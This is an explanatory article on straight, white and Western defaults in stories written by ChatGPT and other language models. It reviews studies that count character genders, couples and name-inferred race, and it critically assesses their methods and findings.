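# Cis-heteronormative, white and Western-centric defaults in ChatGPT-generated stories

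## What it means for a generated story to have a worldview

ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI, writes fiction on request. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word, and it writes a story by making that prediction repeatedly. Several studies report that the characters are mostly straight, white and Western when the user doesn't specify their identities, and that the kind of story changes when the user names another identity.

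Take the request "Write a short story about two people who fall in love." It fixes a plot and a number of characters, and leaves the rest to the model. The two people need names, and a name usually carries a gender and often hints at an ethnicity. They need pronouns, which settle whether the couple is a man and a woman. Their hair and skin may get a description or may not. They have to meet somewhere, do something for a living and run into some obstacle, and the story has to stop at a wedding, a parting or a flat shared with somebody's parents. (Love stories are also what a Brazilian study requested from ChatGPT.)

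An open-ended prompt names no race, gender or sexuality, whereas an identity prompt does, as in "Write a story about two women who fall in love." The characters who appear in response to open-ended prompts are default characters, and a generated story's "worldview" is a pattern in these defaults. The pattern can exist without the model believing anything. A single story cannot reveal it because the same prompt produces different stories on different runs. In *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*, Gillespie (2024) complained that many early researchers prompted a chatbot once and treated the reply as typical. He ran each of his five prompts fifty times on each of four tools, including ChatGPT.

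### Identities that need no mention

Linguists call a form "marked" if it departs from the default by carrying something extra, as the English plural does by adding -s to the singular. *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023) traces how scholars extended this idea from grammar to social groups. American texts typically mention people's race only when they are not white. Gillespie's example is that people say "gay wedding" but not "straight wedding". A marked identity is therefore one that a writer names or explains because it departs from the default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of image generators, draws on scholarship that describes whiteness as unmarked, a norm that goes unnamed and makes other identities look particular.

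Defaults are hard to count in a story because the stronger a default is, the fewer words it needs. For example, a story about a white heroine may never contain the word "white".

### Three charges and what would test them

*Cis-heteronormative* writing treats people who are heterosexual, and neither transgender nor non-binary, as the normal case that needs no mention. Several hundred answers to an open-ended prompt would support the charge if nearly every couple were a man and a woman, or if same-sex couples appeared only when their sexuality was the source of the plot's conflict. Same-sex couples who appeared regularly in stories about other problems, such as money, would count against it. The "cis" half is harder to test. Gillespie points out that a heroine with feminine pronouns could be a transgender woman, so a count of transgender characters includes only those the story explicitly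 identifies as transgender.

The evidence that generated stories default to whiteness is indirect. It includes surnames, descriptions of skin and hair, and, most importantly, whether the stories mention race only for characters who are not white. A varied cast would be evidence against such a default, as would a story that also labels its white characters as white. A character called Emma with no description is weak evidence either way, and a study that codes her as white builds some of its own assumptions into the result.

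A *Western-centric* story treats the settings, values and plots of North America and Western Europe as universal. Values and plots are harder to count than settings, and they can be Western even when the setting is not. For example, a story set in Lagos about a young woman who defies her family to follow her dream has a Nigerian setting but, arguably, an American plot. The language of the request also matters. A user who receives a story about Thanksgiving has more reason to complain if they wrote the request in Portuguese than if they wrote it in English.

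Each charge also needs a baseline, the standard against which a share of characters is too low or too high. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six recent models complete 23,800 very short stories about a talking animal of unstated gender. The animal got a neutral pronoun or none in 57.2% of the stories, was masculine in 40.6% and was feminine in 2.2%. When about 1,300 people completed a nearly identical story, 13.4% of the animals were feminine. The people's stories all took place at a river, but even in the models' river stories the feminine share was only 2.8%. The participants were readers of a data-journalism site and don't represent people in general, but without their stories for comparison, the models' mostly neutral animals could have seemed fair.

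Finkley and colleagues found omission, which means that a group appears less often than a stated baseline would predict. Subordination means that a group does appear, but mostly in weaker roles, such as the struggling student rather than the star. Counting how often a group appears can't detect subordination, so some researchers use close reading, the word-by-word interpretation of a small number of texts. Others give thousands of stories to a model judge, a language model that grades or labels text, sometimes including its own.

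### Who is harmed, how and why

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) uses an existing distinction between allocational and representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly distributes resources or opportunities, such as credit or jobs. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group less favourably than others, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists. Nobody loses a job because a chatbot writes its couples as straight, so any harm from this default would be representational. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) divides representational harm into stereotyping, demeaning and erasure. Omission from stories fits under erasure, if it fits anywhere.

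Blodgett and colleagues surveyed 146 papers on "bias" in language technology. About 16% gave only a vague motive or none, and even papers with a clear motive often failed to explain what was harmful about the behaviour they measured. Some justified studying stereotypes by their supposed effect on, for example, the filtering of job applications, but never measured that effect. Blodgett and colleagues argue that anyone who alleges bias should state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and why, including the value judgement behind the claim. They also ask researchers to treat representational harm as harmful in its own right, which means a study of stories does not need to show an effect on hiring.

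In the love story, the harm might come from omission and fall on queer readers who seldom meet characters like themselves. Gillespie would add readers outside the group, since visibility helps to establish that queer people belong in ordinary public life. Users can ask for a story about two men in love, and Gillespie grants that the tools then comply every time, but this helps only those who ask. Counting characters cannot establish the further causal claim that such stories sustain structural inequality, meaning lasting differences in power and opportunity that institutions and norms produce.

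The "why" is where most of the disagreement sits. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*, a paper that Blodgett co-wrote, list six things that a claim of erasure has to specify:

- who or what is erased;
- where one looks for the erasure;
- which social or historical pattern ought not to be repeated;
- what knowledge the text should reflect;
- what a better alternative would look like;
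- how the text gives its target less emphasis than that alternative would.

Papers most often leave out the alternative, meaning what a model should produce instead. Liu and colleagues criticise a study that compared a model's predictions of country names with the number of English speakers in each country, because it is unclear why the two should match. It is similarly unclear whether the share of queer couples in stories should follow a census, and if so whose, or published fiction, which has its own record of leaving people out. Gillespie thinks that no correct figure exists and that any choice will be political.

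Bias in generated stories can be tested without census figures. *Once Upon a Bias* (2026), a study of children's stories, states its principle in advance: if nobody has stated a preference, changing the gender of the child who will receive the story should not systematically narrow the abilities, activities or roles in it. This standard compares the model's stories with each other. It works well for detecting subordination but much less well for omission, because a model that never writes a queer couple unless asked produces no unprompted stories about one to compare.

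### Where a default can come from

The first possible source of a story's worldview is the model's training text. *Stars, Stripes, and Silicon* (Torrielli, 2024) attributes what its subtitle calls ChatGPT's "All-American, Monochrome, Cis-centric Bias" less to the architecture of the models than to the data companies train them on. These are huge, uncurated collections of mostly American English, in which majority views outnumber the rest. One example is Wikipedia, which is commonly used as training data and where fewer than 15% of contributors are women. Adding more text does not fix the problem, because a larger collection can be just as skewed. Torrielli prefers careful curation to filters that companies add afterwards.

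Torrielli argues this but does not measure it; the paper collects no stories and counts no characters. It barely addresses the "cis-centric" part of its title, since its one remark about LGBTQIA+ people concerns offensive text that targets them, not stories that leave them out. The division of blame is also less clear than it looks, because Torrielli writes that frequency governs which viewpoints a model reproduces and calls this an inherent part of the architecture.

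*Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories* (Lucy and Bamman, 2021) had already provided better evidence for the role of the text. It was an early use of generated fiction to test for bias, on a model that preceded ChatGPT. Lucy and Bamman took ten sentences about each of 2,154 characters from 402 contemporary English-language books, had GPT-3 continue each sentence five times, and compared the results with the passages that followed in the books. Masculine characters outnumbered feminine ones in both the books and the generated stories. Feminine characters appeared more often with topics such as family, emotions and the body, and masculine characters with politics, war and crime. These differences in the generated stories closely matched those in the books (a correlation of 0.84).

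Lucy and Bamman compared pairs of stories in which GPT-3 had continued the same sentence once with "she" and once with "he". The topics still differed by gender, so the differences were not simply due to different prompts. Using powerful verbs for a character in the prompt also did not close the gap in power between female and male characters. These tests did not cover sexuality or race, but the results are what one would expect from a model that learns patterns from its training text.

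Frequency in the training data cannot fully explain what a model writes, however. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four small current models, one of them from OpenAI, for 20,000 stories, using prompts as simple as "Write a story." Of these stories, 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, which included "Elias", "keeper" and "lighthouse". "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in contemporary novels. One of the models, OLMo 3, has public training data, so they could look for the source. The words were rare in its web text, and even among the 78,958 stories in its later training, only 3,053 contained any of them.

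The second source is *training on human preferences*, which is part of that later training. People compare pairs of answers, and the company adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) summarises research which found that these raters lean towards familiar text, and that variety falls mainly at this stage. Hamilton and Mimno's figures are consistent with this. The share of stories with one of the eleven words rises from 3.0% in the worked examples that OLMo 3 imitates to 8.0% in the preference data. They suspect that training steers the model away from adult content and copyrighted characters, towards whatever looks safest, but they did not test this, and they did not test identity. Straight couples are much more common in ordinary fiction than lighthouse keepers called Elias, so Torrielli's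 account may well be right about the couples even if it is wrong about the lighthouse keepers.

*Developers' instructions* are the third source. A company can place hidden text ahead of the user's message, or write rules for sensitive subjects and train the model to follow them. Outsiders mostly have to infer these instructions from odd results. When Gillespie asked for a sketch of a bullied teenager called Riley, one version of Microsoft's Bing avoided pronouns so consistently that it twice produced the word "Rileyself". He thinks this was almost certainly due to a deliberate intervention.

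The last step is *sampling*, in which the software draws the next word using the probabilities the model has assigned to each possible word. A setting called temperature (T) adjusts these probabilities before the draw. The software raises each one to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities stay the same, and below 1 the likely words become more likely.

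Suppose a single word decides whether a woman in the story marries a man or a woman. With invented numbers, say the training text leaves the model with a 90% probability of a man and 10% of a woman, or odds of 9 to 1. Preference training then triples those odds, and the software samples at a temperature of 0.5, which squares them.

| Stage | Odds | Share of straight couples | Same-sex couples in 1,000 stories |
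|---|---|---|---|
| After the training text | 9 to 1 | 90% | 100 |
| After preference training | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 36 |
| After sampling at T = 0.5 | 729 to 1 | 99.9% | about 1 |

Some software also discards unlikely words before the draw. If it keeps only the most likely words that together reach 90%, the word originally favored 9 to 1 is chosen every time.

In practice, sampling is probably the least important of the four. Finkley and colleagues varied the temperature and saw little change in the animals' gender, and five of their six models had a normal temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) also expresses doubt that changing how single words are drawn can restore variety to whole narratives. The reason may be that higher temperatures barely weaken a strong default. If earlier training has already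 pushed a default's probability to 99.9%, raising the temperature to 1.25 lowers it only to 99.6%.

A user who has seen only one story cannot tell whether the model writes straight couples 90% or 99.9% of the time. Fifty runs distinguish the two rates fairly well, because the chance that all fifty produce straight couples is about 0.5% at the lower rate and about 95% at the higher one.

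## Love stories requested from ChatGPT

In *“Ser ou não ser” digno de uma história de amor*, Corazza, Silva and Neves (2024), applied linguists at the State University of Campinas in Brazil, describe a conversation with ChatGPT. They knew little about the chatbot and wanted to see what it could do as a writer. They asked it in Portuguese to "create a love story", and variants such as "a short love story" and "the story of a couple" brought much the same results. They used ChatGPT 3.5 because it was free, while GPT-4 required a subscription. They questioned ChatGPT about its stories instead of collecting stories for a count, so their evidence is a dialogue and should be read in order.

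### The conversation

Every story was about romantic love between two people, rather than love for a mother, a friend or a dog. When the researchers asked about this, ChatGPT replied that romance is a common request and that the story was meant to be pleasant and familiar. A model's explanation of its own output is also generated text, and can't establish why the model produced that output. This explanation is reasonable, though, because *história de amor*, like "love story", is the ordinary name for a romance, so the couples are a better place to look for a default than the choice of romance.

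In one story, Lucas and Sofia are destined to meet in a small town among green hills. In another, Sofia and Thomas marry on the beach where they first met. When the researchers asked why it had assumed a heterosexual couple, ChatGPT apologised "if" its earlier answer had presupposed one, attributed this to the internet text in its training data, and offered to adapt the story if the user preferred a couple of "a different orientation". Corazza and colleagues point out that users have to specify any other kind of couple, which makes those couples exceptions. The word "different" has the same effect because it defines other orientations by how they differ from heterosexuality.

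They then asked for a love story "between a couple" and hoped that the model would pick up on the previous exchange. The story was about Liam and Alex, a name used for both men and women, and it described Alex as "a talented and fearless young woman". Portuguese grammar explains part of the result. Articles and many adjectives are gendered, so Alex's gender has to be clear almost at once, while a story in English can keep using "they", as a few of Gillespie's did. But a male Alex would have been just as easy to write. The wording of the request may have mattered more. *Casal*, the Portuguese for "couple", often means a male and a female, and Brazilians with a son and a daughter say that they have a *casal* of children, so the word may have led the model to write about a man and a woman.

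The researchers next asked what colour Alex and Liam were. ChatGPT replied that this was up to the user, as the writer of the story. To test whether the choice was open, they asked for a physical description of Alex, specifying that she was "a beautiful and rich young woman". The description gave her fair skin and blue-green eyes. They then told ChatGPT that Alex was in fact a Black woman. ChatGPT apologised for "the lack of diversity" in the earlier description and supplied a new one.

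| | Alex as "beautiful and rich" | Alex once the user says she is Black |
|---|---|---|
| Hair | long and silky, in perfect waves | black and voluminous, a "majestic crown" |
| Skin | fair and smooth, with a hint of peach | dark and radiant |
| Eyes | between deep green and intense blue | no mention |
| Figure | slender | curvy |
| Clothes | impeccable, in the latest fashion | contemporary fashion mixed with her culture, in vibrant colours |
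| Bearing | mystery and sweetness | confidence, and pride in her heritage |

The second Alex is still rich, elegant and "magnetic". Corazza and colleagues nevertheless call her description racist. They think it makes her exotic and gives her an authenticity that recalls old ideas of Black people as closer to nature. They also think the curves and bold patterns turn her into an object of desire. Larger samples would be needed to tell whether ChatGPT usually writes Black women this way, but in this pair only the Black Alex has a heritage. The fair Alex follows fashion and has no stated origin.

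Even so, the comparison is a little uneven. The researchers had just corrected the model about Alex's race, so its reply was about race. They never told it that Alex was white, and if they had, it might have given Alex a heritage too.

Their last printed request was for "an intersectional love story". Intersectionality is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's term for the way forms of subordination such as racism and sexism combine. ChatGPT wrote about Maya, a biracial artist, and Marcus, a young man in a wheelchair, and included a multicultural festival and portraits of "intersectional people". The researchers found the couple so artificial that they gave up before the end. They also say that this was the only request that led ChatGPT away from the dominant pattern without naming particular identities. The story departed from that pattern less than they suggest. ChatGPT varied the characters'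 race and bodies but still wrote a straight couple, even though the prompt all but demanded variety.

The preachy tone is less surprising, since the prompt used the vocabulary of critical theory, which few people would use to ask for a romance. But steering a model away from one cliché can easily produce another. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the character names that a model used most, it began to overuse new ones, including many that real people don't have.

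### Whiteness without the word "white"

Corazza and colleagues conclude that Alex can only be white, although her description never uses *branca*, the Portuguese word for a white woman. They point to her fair skin, silky hair and light eyes, and to Brazilian ideals of female beauty in the 1920s and 1930s. Those ideals drew on ancient Greece and on the eugenics of the time, and made pale skin a sign of health, status, wealth and cleanliness. They argue that Alex, who is beautiful, rich and peach-skinned and seems ready to meet a prince, closely matches these ideals, and they read "peach" as a euphemism for white.

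The paper calls the couples white in general, which is fairly convincing for Alex but much less so for the other characters. It doesn't describe the skin or hair of Sofia, Thomas, Lucas or Liam, and their names don't show that they are white, since Lucas and Sofia are ordinary names in Brazil.

The researchers had also specified that Alex was beautiful and rich. If a model gives fair skin to nine in ten women whatever the prompt, whiteness is its default. If it gives fair skin to only half of all women but to nine in ten of the beautiful and rich ones, it associates whiteness with status, which is arguably worse. A single description of a beautiful, rich woman would look the same in both cases. The researchers could have told them apart by asking for Alex with no adjectives, and then for a plain Alex and a poor one.

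The evidence that the stories are Western is weaker still. The paper finds in them a worldview that it calls capitalist and attributes to the "Global North", meaning the richer and formerly colonising countries. The supporting evidence is fairy-tale plots, a few English-sounding names and a wealthy heroine, but her wealth came from the prompt. The towns are unnamed, with hills and beaches, and nothing in the printed passages places them outside Brazil.

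### Apologies and silence

Whenever Corazza and colleagues questioned a story's characters, ChatGPT apologised. They read these apologies as public relations, and compare them to an example from a Brazilian podcast about wineries whose workers had laboured in conditions close to slavery. A local business association had issued a statement blaming welfare programmes for the labour shortage. ChatGPT's statement for the same situation contained an apology and a promise of action. The researchers accept that ChatGPT's version was kinder, but they think it only imitated what press offices write in a crisis.

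The researchers find the same habits in ChatGPT's replies about love stories. The phrase "Sorry if" presents a mistake as possible without acknowledging that anyone made one. Apologizing for not meeting "your expectations" shifts the problem to the user.

This reading fits only the two evasive apologies among the four they quote. The other two admit the fault outright, one for the lack of diversity and one for a "continued error" with the pronouns of a character called Sophie. It is also unclear how much any of the four reveals, because a chatbot that has learned to be polite may apologise after any complaint. The researchers could have tested this by complaining about something a story had not done.

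What ChatGPT wrote after apologising is better evidence than the apologies. The researchers report that when they asked for more "inclusive" versions, ChatGPT returned to the white and cis-heteronormative patterns it had just apologised for. Their printed example, the move from Sofia and Thomas to Alex and Liam, can be explained without hypocrisy, because the model had offered to write another kind of couple if the user asked for one, and the next request didn't ask. Corazza and colleagues themselves say that it was answering the immediate command and ignoring the earlier exchange. The example therefore shows that asking "why did you assume this?" does not work as an instruction for the next story.

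Sophie's case may be stronger evidence, because a "continued" error implies that the user corrected the pronouns and the model kept getting them wrong. It is also the closest the paper comes to evidence for the "cis" part of its claim. But the paper quotes only the apology, so a reader can't tell who Sophie was, which pronouns were right or how often the model got them wrong.

The argument about silence rests on a theory of language. The philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances are actions. A person who says "I do" at a wedding, for example, is marrying someone, not reporting a marriage. Judith Butler applied a version of this idea to gender, arguing that people sustain its norms by repeating them. On this view, a love story repeats a norm about who gets to have love. Corazza and colleagues add the queer theorist Eve Sedgwick's remark that silence is a speech act too, since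 it legitimises the existing order. In their view, a story that never mentions lesbians supports the norm by appearing neutral. Their title uses Hamlet's question to make the same point, that some people have to ask whether they count as existing while others simply "are".

Any story leaves out nearly everybody, so the absence of lesbians from a single romance about Sofia and Thomas is not enough to show a heteronormative default. The argument needs a pattern across many stories. It also needs evidence of how the stories affect readers, because the paper draws on data colonialism and the danger of a "single story" to claim that generated stories help to make the social world, and the researchers did not measure those effects.

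### What a close reading can establish

Corazza and colleagues write that ChatGPT produced a white, straight couple in every interaction unless it was given an identity marker. They don't report the number of interactions, and they left out the details of most of them because the results were so similar. This is normal for an interpretive essay, but it means readers can't tell how many stories support the claim or check how the researchers chose which ones to print. They didn't compare ChatGPT with other models or with love stories written by people, Brazilian or otherwise, so the paper doesn't show whether the model is more conventional than published romances.

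Still, one conversation is enough to show that ChatGPT could produce these texts in reply to these requests. Counting would also have missed some of what the researchers noticed. A program that scored the two descriptions of Alex for positive language would have rated both highly and probably found little difference. Someone had to read them side by side to see that one describes the woman's heritage while the other describes her clothes. Close reading is good for finding such differences, which later researchers can then count.

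Gillespie had already counted the couples in English-language stories. In March and April 2023, he asked his four tools for a story in which two people meet, fall in love and live happily ever after, and received 198 stories. In 177 of them, one character had masculine pronouns and the other feminine. Another 20 left a pronoun unspecified but otherwise resembled the rest. One couple, in a story by Google's Bard, was definitely queer, while three stories ended with a character's death despite the request for a happy ending.

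His second prompt was about two people whose parents object to their marriage at a holiday gathering. The 200 resulting stories again included only one queer couple, again from Bard. In that story, the parents objected because of the couple's sexuality. In all the others, where the couple was straight or had no stated gender, the parents objected for other reasons.

None of the 100 stories ChatGPT wrote was definitely queer. The true rate could still have been as high as 3%, since a model with that rate would write 100 stories without a queer couple about 5% of the time. Even at that rate, queer couples would be rare. Together with the Brazilian conversation, these stories are good evidence that the version of ChatGPT available in 2023 wrote straight couples by default in two languages.

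Gillespie's second prompt also gives stronger evidence of Western settings than the Portuguese stories do. Of the 154 stories that named the holiday, 139 named Thanksgiving, and the rest named Christmas, Easter or the Fourth of July. But he wrote in English, and he notes that the tools may have used his location.

### One pronoun changed

These studies show what a model writes when the user doesn't specify the couple, but not how easily that choice can be changed. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, tested this by changing a single pronoun. The test covered only Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the American company Anthropic, and not ChatGPT. The prompt asked for a very brief, realistic love story about a nurse, with named characters.

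In one version of the test, the model answered freely. In the other four, Rios-Sialer supplied the opening words of the answer, and the model continued as though it had written them itself, a technique called prefilling. The shortest opening was "At the altar, the nurse and", and the other three added "her partner", "his partner" or "their partner". For each version, the model wrote 201 stories, 200 by random sampling at a temperature of 1 and one by always choosing the most likely next word.

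Three model judges (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) then answered four yes-or-no questions about each of the 1,005 stories, and Rios-Sialer averaged their answers.

| Opening of the answer | Nurse is a man | Nurse is a woman | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 1.7% | 72.6% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 2.3% | 91.7% | 94.9% | 3.3% |
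| The same, plus "her partner" | 0.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 0.7% |
| The same, plus "his partner" | 86.7% | 11.6% | 68.3% | 19.9% |
| The same, plus "their partner" | 3.5% | 79.1% | 89.9% | 0.7% |

When no opening was supplied, no judge found a same-sex couple in any of the 201 stories. The nurse was almost always called Sarah and the man Marcus. Repeated names are a separate issue. Across the 20 recent models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues tested, two characters picked at random from one model's stories shared a name about 7% of the time. An opening with "her partner" kept same-sex couples below 1% of stories, while one with "his partner" raised them to about one in five. The word "partner" can't explain the difference, because it appears in both openings.

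Rios-Sialer concludes that the model associates male nurses with same-sex relationships. The figures support this, but the paper's own reference data make it less clear that the bias is in the stories about men. Because no American survey of the nursing workforce records sexual orientation, Rios-Sialer uses a study with a self-selected sample, in which 41.8% of male nurses and 12.0% of female nurses were lesbian, gay or bisexual. By that measure, the model does not give male nurses male partners too often when it does so 20% of the time.

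The women are further from the reference, at 0.7% against 12.0%. Both reference figures are surely too high, since the nurses chose to take part and many bisexual people have a partner of another sex. But the reference figure for women is seventeen times the figure in the stories, so a large gap would remain even if the reference were much too high. The clearest finding in the table may be that this model hardly ever writes a lesbian nurse, even when the opening says "her partner" and leaves the partner's gender open.

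The phrase "their partner" could have introduced a non-binary nurse, but according to Rios-Sialer, the model took "their" to refer to the couple and wrote about Sarah and Marcus again. The test can't measure much beyond that because the judges' questions cover only men, women and two kinds of couple. In one of the printed stories, the model calls a student nurse named Jordan "they" throughout, which none of the questions would have captured.

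Some stories overrode the supplied words. In one, the nurse and "his partner" say their vows at the altar, but later in the same sentence the woman has to leave for a shift at 6 a.m., so the nurse is now Sarah instead of Marcus. *ProText* (2026), a dataset for measuring how models misgender people, contains a similar change. A GPT model rewrote a text in which Eli Thompson cooks dinner for "the husband", and in the new version Eli waits for "her husband". Eli is usually a man's name, but the model made the character a woman and the marriage straight. Such cases were rare, since all the additional mistakes of this general kind affected 2.2% of the data.

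The model judges sometimes disagreed. In the stories without a supplied opening, Claude Opus found a female nurse in 60% and GPT-5 in 86%. The three judges each read one of these stories differently, and GPT-5 found no couple in it, although Sarah, who works in intensive care, agrees to move in with Marcus. Estimates of same-sex couples after "his partner" ranged from 16% to 24%. These disagreements do not undermine the zero in the first row or the large difference between "his" and "her". The choice of profession is a more serious limitation, because nursing has a strong feminine stereotype and the pronouns might have had a different effect in a story about an engineer.

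### Newer models

The 2023 pattern of straight couples continued after ChatGPT 3.5, but not in every later model. Rios-Sialer tested the October 2024 version of Claude and found that the couples it wrote without specific instructions were as uniformly straight as ChatGPT's had been. But Pohl reports for the University of California that a quarter of the GPT-4 stories in one study had same-sex love interests.

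Part of the evidence on GPT-5 comes from requests that specify the couple. In *Safe but scripted*, Lai (2026) collected 120 romances from GPT-5 and three other models, using ten prompts, each in versions for two men, two women, and a man and a woman. Lai found no overt bias, such as turning lovers into friends, but the three kinds of couple got different scripts. The script for a man and a woman was conventional enough that Lai named it the "Default Template". Because the prompts specified the couple, the study can't show which couples the models would have chosen.

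*Generated Straight* comes closer to that question, although it uses images. Its author had GPT-5 write one-sentence summaries of lesbian films, then asked for a film still based on each summary without repeating the word "lesbian". Six of the 17 stills showed a straight couple. For example, a summary about a graphic designer and a "free-spirited local" became a picture of a man and a woman. Nine stills kept two women together, mostly those based on the summaries that said most plainly that both characters were women. The author also requested posters from titles that GPT-5 had invented for lesbian films. None of the 17 posters looked queer to her, and she thinks most viewers would agree. The sample is small, and one person judged it.

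## Half a million short stories with no identity requested

Gillespie's 100 ChatGPT love stories show that queer couples were rare, but the sample is too small to show how rare, and it covers only courtship and a family holiday. *Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) used open-ended prompts to collect 500,000 stories about school, work and relationships from five models. The title refers both to letting models choose their characters and to letting companies release models with little regulation. The team published fuller results in a later conference paper, *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, and a journal version in *Nature Communications* in 2026.

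### Two prompts for each scenario

The models were ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. Between 16 August and 7 November 2023, the researchers gave each model 100 prompts, 1,000 times each, with the default settings consumers get. The prompts cover 50 everyday scenarios in the United States: 15 school subjects ("Learning"), 15 occupations ("Labor") and 20 situations between romantic partners, friends or siblings ("Love"). Every prompt asks for a story of 100 words or less and contains the word "American".

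Each scenario has a power-neutral prompt and a power-laden one, which adds a stronger and a weaker role.

| Domain | Power-neutral | Power-laden |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | an American student who excels in science class | an American star student who mentors a struggling student in science class |
| Labor | an American doctor who works an overtime shift | an American doctor who provides critical care for a patient |
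| Love | two American romantic partners who go on a date | an American who pays the bill on a date with a partner |

The neutral prompts test whether the model omits some identities, while the power-laden ones test whether it puts them in subordinate roles. A power-laden prompt specifies which role is stronger, but the model assigns an identity to each role. If a model did not associate identity with status, its star students and struggling students would have the same mix of names.

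A doctor clearly has power over a patient, but the power difference is less clear in some of the other scenarios. For example, someone who learns a hobby from a friend counts as the weaker character, although few people would feel demeaned if a friend taught them to cook.

### How a first name becomes a statistic

Half a million stories are too many to label by hand, so the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT 3.5 to find each character's name and the gendered words that referred to that character, such as "she", "Mr" or "boyfriend". They trained it on 150 examples that they had labelled themselves. Models without this extra training did worse on less common identities, such as non-binary characters.

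To check the results, Shieh and colleagues labelled another 4,600 stories by hand. Precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, was 98.0% for gender and 98.1% for names. Recall, the share of the correct answers that the model finds, was 97.0% for gender and 99.3% for names. These averages are high but less reassuring for small groups. If 2% of the gender labels are wrong and fewer than 0.5% of characters are non-binary, even a few of those errors could noticeably change the non-binary count.

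The researchers sorted characters into feminine, masculine and non-binary. A character called "they" counts as non-binary, so the category can include characters whose gender the story leaves open. In stories about romantic partners, the two characters' genders give six possible pairs, such as a man and a woman or two non-binary people. Like Gillespie's pronoun counts, this method can't identify transgender characters. It also can't identify a woman with a boyfriend as bisexual.

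Race was harder to measure because about 91% of the stories referred to people by first name only. The researchers estimated race from these names using Florida voter registrations, which record the self-reported race of 27.4 million people. For example, 88.0% of voters named John are White, and 86.9% of those named Juan are Latino. The Florida records put Middle Eastern and North African people and Pacific Islanders in broader categories, so the researchers used a second dataset, based on countries of origin, to estimate these two groups.

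The next step was *fractional counting*, which divides each character among the racial groups in these proportions. A story about John adds 0.88 of a White character and splits the other 0.12 among the remaining groups. A group's share of the characters is the average of its shares in their names:

*share of a group = (group's share in name 1 + … + group's share in name n) / n*

The researchers then calculated two ratios:

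*representation ratio = group's share of the characters / group's share of the US population*

*subordination ratio = group's share of the weaker characters / group's share of the stronger characters*

A representation ratio below 1 means omission, and a subordination ratio above 1 means subordination.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model uses only two names, and that 10% of people named Emily and 70% of people named Rosa are Latino. In 100 neutral stories, the model names 90 characters Emily and 10 Rosa. The Latino share is (90 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.70) / 100, or 16%. If Latinos make up 20% of the population, the representation ratio is 16/20, or 0.8. In 100 power-laden stories, the star students are 95 Emilys and 5 Rosas, and the struggling students are 40 Emilys and 60 Rosas. The Latino share is 13% among the stars and 46% among the struggling students, so the subordination ratio is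 46/13, or about 3.5.

More than half of the Latino share in those neutral stories comes from characters named Emily, whom most readers would probably imagine as white. If the model had named every character Emily, the representation ratio would still be 0.5. Fractional counting avoids the mistake of treating every Emily as white, but it can hide that a model almost never writes a character whom readers would recognise as Latino.

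It can hide subordination too. Rosa is the struggling student 12 times as often as she is the star, but the ratio for all Latino characters is only 3.5. The researchers added a measure that focuses on distinctive names. They calculated the subordination ratio separately for each gender, using only names above a threshold, such as 30% Latino. They repeated this for every threshold from 1% to 100% and took the median. In the invented example the median is 12, because thresholds of 10% and above exclude Emily.

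### Maria, Juan and the star student

In the neutral stories, between 71.0% and 84.1% of characters were White, depending on the model and the domain. Shieh and colleagues put White people's share of the American population at 59.3%. No other group's share exceeded 13.2%, the figure for Latino characters in Claude 2.0's stories about relationships. Across the three domains, the median representation ratios ranged from 1.25 to 1.34 for White characters and from 0.22 to 0.66 for other groups, which means the other groups appeared 1.5 to 4.5 times less often than expected from the census.

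The power-laden stories were much more lopsided. The table shows how often some common names appeared in the five models' combined classroom stories, of which 75,000 were neutral and 75,000 were power-laden.

| Name and its most likely group | Neutral | Star student | Struggling student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah (White) | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John (White) | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |
| Maria (Latino) | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
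| Juan (Latino) | 8 | 12 | 2,213 |
| Jamal (Black) | 9 | 40 | 211 |
| Ahmed (Middle Eastern or North African) | 0 | 0 | 134 |
| Priya (Asian) | 0 | 52 | 21 |
| Amari (Black) | 176 | 1,251 | 2 |

Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the power-laden classroom stories and the star in 0.5%. Across all five models, Juan was the struggling student 184 times as often as he was the star. In a short 2025 abstract of the study, Shieh and colleagues reported that Claude 2.0 cast Juan as the struggling student 1,380 times and as the star once. The other four models together cast him as the struggling student 833 times and as the star 11 times, a ratio of about 76 to 1.

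Amari and Priya are exceptions, and PaLM 2 wrote all of their star roles. In workplace stories, however, Priya appeared 490 times in the weaker role, typically as a new employee, and never in the stronger role or in a neutral story.

The pattern does not depend on a few names. Using the measure for distinctive names, Shieh and colleagues compared roles for each combination of race, gender, domain and model. Asian, Black, Latino, and Middle Eastern or North African characters were more often in the weaker role in 104 of 120 combinations, compared with only one of 30 for White characters. This is stronger evidence than any single ratio, because a ratio can be very large when a name almost never appears in the stronger role.

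According to the conference paper's abstract, the models are "hundreds to thousands of times more likely to omit or subordinate" minority characters. This is true of subordination for some distinctive names in some models. The highest subordination figure in the paper's main text is 1,308.6, for Latino boys in Claude 2.0's classroom stories. The abstract's wording describes omission poorly, since the largest median shortfall for any racial group was less than fivefold.

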